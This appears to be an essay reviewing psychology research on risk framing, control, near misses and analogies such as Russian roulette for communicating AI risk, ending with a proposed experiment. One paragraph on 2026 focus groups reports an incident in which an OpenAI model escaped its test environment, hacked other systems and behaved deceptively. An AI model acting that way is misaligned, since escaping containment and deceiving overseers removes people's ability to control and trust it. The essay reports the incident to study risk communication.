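People can also become bolder when they see a series of bets as a whole. In *On the Framing of Multiple Prospects* (1992), Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky found that most participants rejected a favourable bet if they could play it once but accepted it if they could play it repeatedly, much like Samuelson's lunch companion. When Redelmeier and Tversky singled out one bet from a larger set, people tended to go back to judging it on its own. Physicians also made different choices when they considered one case at a time than when they considered the broader picture.

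Many later experiments have confirmed that people accept favourable bets more readily when they will play them several times, especially if they see the possible totals. Some participants in a 1982 experiment by Montgomery and Adelbratt said that calculation was irrelevant to a bet they would play only once. The effect may not extend to medicine. *Are Medical Treatments for Individuals and Groups Like Single-Play and Multiple-Play Gambles?* asked 69 young doctors and medical students and 99 undergraduates to rank nine flu vaccines and the option of no vaccine. Their willingness to vaccinate did not differ significantly between decisions for one patient and decisions for a large group.

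The seat belt and betting results are consistent if taking a longer view makes good bets look better and bad ones look worse. A player who wins $200 or loses $100 on each coin toss has a 50% chance of being behind after one toss, but only a 19% chance after five. If the amounts are reversed, those are the player's chances of being ahead. Webb and Shu (2017), in *Is broad bracketing always better?*, tested several kinds of bet, including unfavourable ones and ones that could only lose. People made better choices on every kind when they considered the repeated decisions together.

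These experiments are a poor guide to ruin, because no later toss can reverse it. Someone who has learned from ordinary bets that wins and losses even out over time would badly misjudge a repeated risk of ruin, and a comparison with roulette could correct that mistake.

### Taking risks and gambling

People who take risks for a living often reject the comparison with gambling. James March and Zur Shapira's *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), which reviewed studies of executives, found that managers paid little attention to estimates of probability and made a "sharp distinction between taking risks and gambling". Shapira's *Risk Taking* later reported a survey of 700 managers, who tended to imagine how events might unfold instead of estimating probabilities, and cared a great deal about staying in control and avoiding especially dangerous results.

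Other people behave similarly when they face a realistic problem, which suggests that this isn't just how managers like to see themselves. Huber, Wider and Huber (1997), in *Active information search and complete information presentation in naturalistic risky decision tasks*, gave 32 non-students two such problems. Some participants received all the information at the start, as in a typical betting experiment. Others read a short description and had to ask for any other information. Only a minority of those who had to ask were interested in probabilities, and none of them used precise ones. Participants were more concerned with finding other options, controlling the danger, and planning for the worst case.

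Oswald Huber calls an extra action that makes a risky option safer a "risk-defusing operator". His review *Risky Decisions* gives vaccination and insurance as examples. In another experiment from his group, with 80 people, participants who found such an action for one option usually chose that option. Those who didn't look for one, or couldn't find one, most often chose the option whose worst outcome was least bad. People who follow that rule will generally refuse an option that could end in catastrophe.

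Researchers outside Huber's group have found similar patterns. *Risk defusing in decisions by probability of detection of harm* (Kirchler, Hoelzl and Huber, 2010) lists several of their studies. Wilke, Haug and Funke (2008) extended the method to dangers that affect whole societies. They interviewed 120 people about three problems each, with 90 interviews for each of four problem types.

| Type of risk | Example | Asked about probability | Mentioned attitudes or principles | Chose the riskier option |
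|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Measles | 53 of 90 | 5 of 90 | 71% |
| Medium | Carcinogenic substances | 45 of 90 | 12 of 90 | 58% |
| Catastrophic | Bird flu pandemic | 48 of 90 | 13 of 90 | 56% |
| Global | Genetically modified food | 20 of 90 | 25 of 90 | 37% |

For global risks, which participants in a pilot study had rated as severe and irreversible, people asked least about probability and most about ways to control the danger. They were also least willing to take the risk. Each type included only three problems, and the subject of a problem affected people's questions more than its type did, so the exact figures may not generalise.

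It makes sense to ask how to reduce a risk if the odds depend on what people do. But people who never ask what the odds are can't tell when they have done enough, because a precaution that halves the danger may be enough when the odds are one in a million and far too little when they are one in three.

A comparison with a gamble might encourage the opposite mistake. In an experiment with 54 people, Huber and Huber (2008), *Gambles vs. quasi-realistic scenarios*, found that participants asked more about probability, and less about ways to defuse the risk, when the problem was a gamble. A second experiment, with 36 people, supported their explanation that people ask for the kind of information they expect a situation to offer. This is the closest evidence that a roulette analogy makes people forget about precautions. But Huber and Huber compared actual gambles with realistic problems, and someone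 who reads that AI is like Russian roulette still knows that it is not literally that game.

### Control that changes nothing

People also believe they have control when they don't, which the psychologist Ellen Langer called the illusion of control in 1975. In her best-known experiment, office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar. Those who had picked their own ticket wanted $8.67 on average to sell it, while those who had no choice of ticket wanted $1.96. *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* describes a similar result with 40 volunteers playing a simulated slot machine. They rated their chances of winning higher when they chose the symbol to play than when a computer chose it.

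Slovic and colleagues attributed some of drivers' reluctance to wear seat belts to the same illusion. Drivers believe they can control the dangers of the road, and in various countries 75% to 90% consider themselves better than average.

A vaccine changes the chance of illness, but picking a lottery ticket does not change the chance of winning, so the participants in Huber's experiments were not making Langer's mistake just by asking for precautions. With a new technology, it can be hard to tell whether people's actions would change the risk. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* is about a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which 59% of Americans supported in an earlier survey. Among those who disagreed, 8.8% argued that AI would be under our control, and they may be right, but only if the means of control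 work.

### Near misses

A close call can strengthen false confidence. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, while the failed manager's ratings differed significantly from those of the other two.

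In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley paid students to operate a simulated Mars rover whose wheels could be damaged. All the students saw data on past failures, but only some also read a paragraph about near misses, and those students made riskier choices. Dillon and Tinsley found that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. A lower estimate based on the near misses might have justified the riskier choices.

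How people respond to a near miss also depends on how they interpret it. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, who found that people take more risks after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that did not occur. Dillon explains in *Close encounters* that people become more willing to take precautions if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. She gives the example of trees that happen to shield a house from a mudslide. The owner can conclude that the house is safe or that the next slide may miss the trees.

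The effect does not appear everywhere. Dillon also describes research by Dow and Cutter on two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated before the first, which struck North Carolina instead. The false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions when the second hurricane approached.

Russian roulette makes the second interpretation almost unavoidable, since nobody thinks an empty chamber proves the gun is safe. Feynman used the comparison against NASA's managers for this reason. But the comparison may not completely remove the feeling of safety. *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near‐misses* reports two wheel-of-fortune experiments, with 51 and 104 people, in which participants felt luckier after narrowly escaping a large penalty.

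The comparison could also discourage people from investigating near misses, because a click leaves the player nothing to repair.

### Have researchers tested the analogies?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether comparisons with roulette, an unsafe plane or risky surgery improve people's judgement of nuclear, climate or AI risk. The most closely related studies are about other ways of communicating the danger of AI.

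In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages drawn from a set of 18. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about human extinction did worst. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to relate to a danger they have never experienced anything like. If so, a roulette analogy might make the danger easier to relate to, because roulette is familiar, but it might also be a stronger reminder of death. However, they compared messages about different subjects, not different ways of explaining the same subject, and a message can be compelling without being accurate.

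In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI to focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women, who recorded their reactions as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), warnings from the heads of AI companies did not persuade conservatives that catastrophe was plausible. The second round replaced those warnings with a real incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Listeners took the danger much more seriously, as one would expect if they saw the incident as a near miss. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain the whole difference.

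The groups supported specific safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Some conservative men also feared that nothing would restrain China if the United States held back. The roulette analogy omits this concern because it has only one player.

Stronger arguments don't reliably increase worry either. In four polls, the research group AI Impacts had about 570 people estimate how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a similar loss of power, before and after seeing one of eleven arguments. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that far more people in the first poll lowered their estimate than raised it, though AI Impacts calls the survey "small and scrappy". The forum post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* recommends analogies that are easy to picture, but its example is a growing population of AI workers, not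 a gamble.

A test of analogies could borrow methods from other studies. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned each AI expert one of four passages, including one by Stuart Russell. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) measured people's views before and after they read descriptions of AI that did or did not use human terms. It also included a set of alarming articles to check that a single reading could change opinions at all.

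### An experiment that could settle it

A good experiment would measure whether an analogy helps people choose well, not just whether it alarms them. Suppose participants start with 100 points, which they can exchange for money. They can join an imaginary nine-year project that pays 10 more points if it succeeds and costs them everything if it fails. The risk of failure is 2% a year, or 16.6% over the nine years, about the same as in Russian roulette. Researchers would give each participant one of three sets of facts.

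| Facts | Average points from going ahead | Average points from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is fixed and refusing is safe | 92 | 100 |
| Precautions cut the risk to 0.5% a year | 105 | 100 |
| The risk is fixed, and refusing has a 20% chance of losing everything | 92 | 80 |

By this measure, people should refuse in the first case, which resembles roulette. They should take precautions and go ahead in the second, which resembles a plane that engineers can repair, and go ahead in the third, which resembles surgery for a fatal disease.

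One group would read only the yearly risk. A second would read both the yearly and the nine-year risk, and three more would read both figures along with one of the analogies. Comparing the first two groups would show whether people overlook how risk accumulates, without the persuasive statements that complicate the seat belt study. Comparing the second group with the three analogy groups would show what the analogies add to the figures.

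The roulette analogy would be distorting its readers' judgement if they refused in all three cases, as would the surgery analogy if its readers went ahead in all three. An analogy would be useful if its readers adjusted their decisions to the facts at least as well as people who saw only the numbers. The study would need about 800 people for each combination of facts and description, or about 12,000 in total, to detect a ten-point difference in how strongly two groups respond to a change in the facts. A smaller follow-up could use real descriptions of nuclear, climate and AI risk, and question people again a month later.

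### Which errors to expect

Until someone runs such an experiment, the existing studies support some cautious predictions. People who think of a danger as one gamble are likely to ask about the odds but not how to change them, so they may refuse a risk they could have made acceptable. People who think of it as an activity they manage from year to year are likely to ignore how the risk adds up, trust precautions that don't work, and mistake luck for skill. The evidence on near misses is the most convincing, while the evidence that gambles discourage people from looking for precautions comes mainly from two small experiments.

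The plane and surgery comparisons probably have their own drawbacks, although nobody seems to have measured them. Passengers can rely on inspectors who know how to certify an aircraft, so readers may assume that such inspectors exist for AI. A patient with a fatal disease has a strong reason to accept surgery, so readers may not ask whether refusing AI would be as dangerous as refusing the operation.

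People's position may also affect which mistake they make. Slovic and colleagues thought that road safety officials and drivers frustrated one another because officials considered millions of trips and drivers considered one. In disputes about AI, a developer deciding on the next release is like the driver. The developer has some control and a record of earlier releases that did no great harm, both of which encourage overconfidence. A member of the public has neither, and may think only of the gun in the Russian roulette analogy. Both would be better off with a risk estimate that comes with its time period and assumed precautions, such as "17% over nine years, or 4% with these safeguards".
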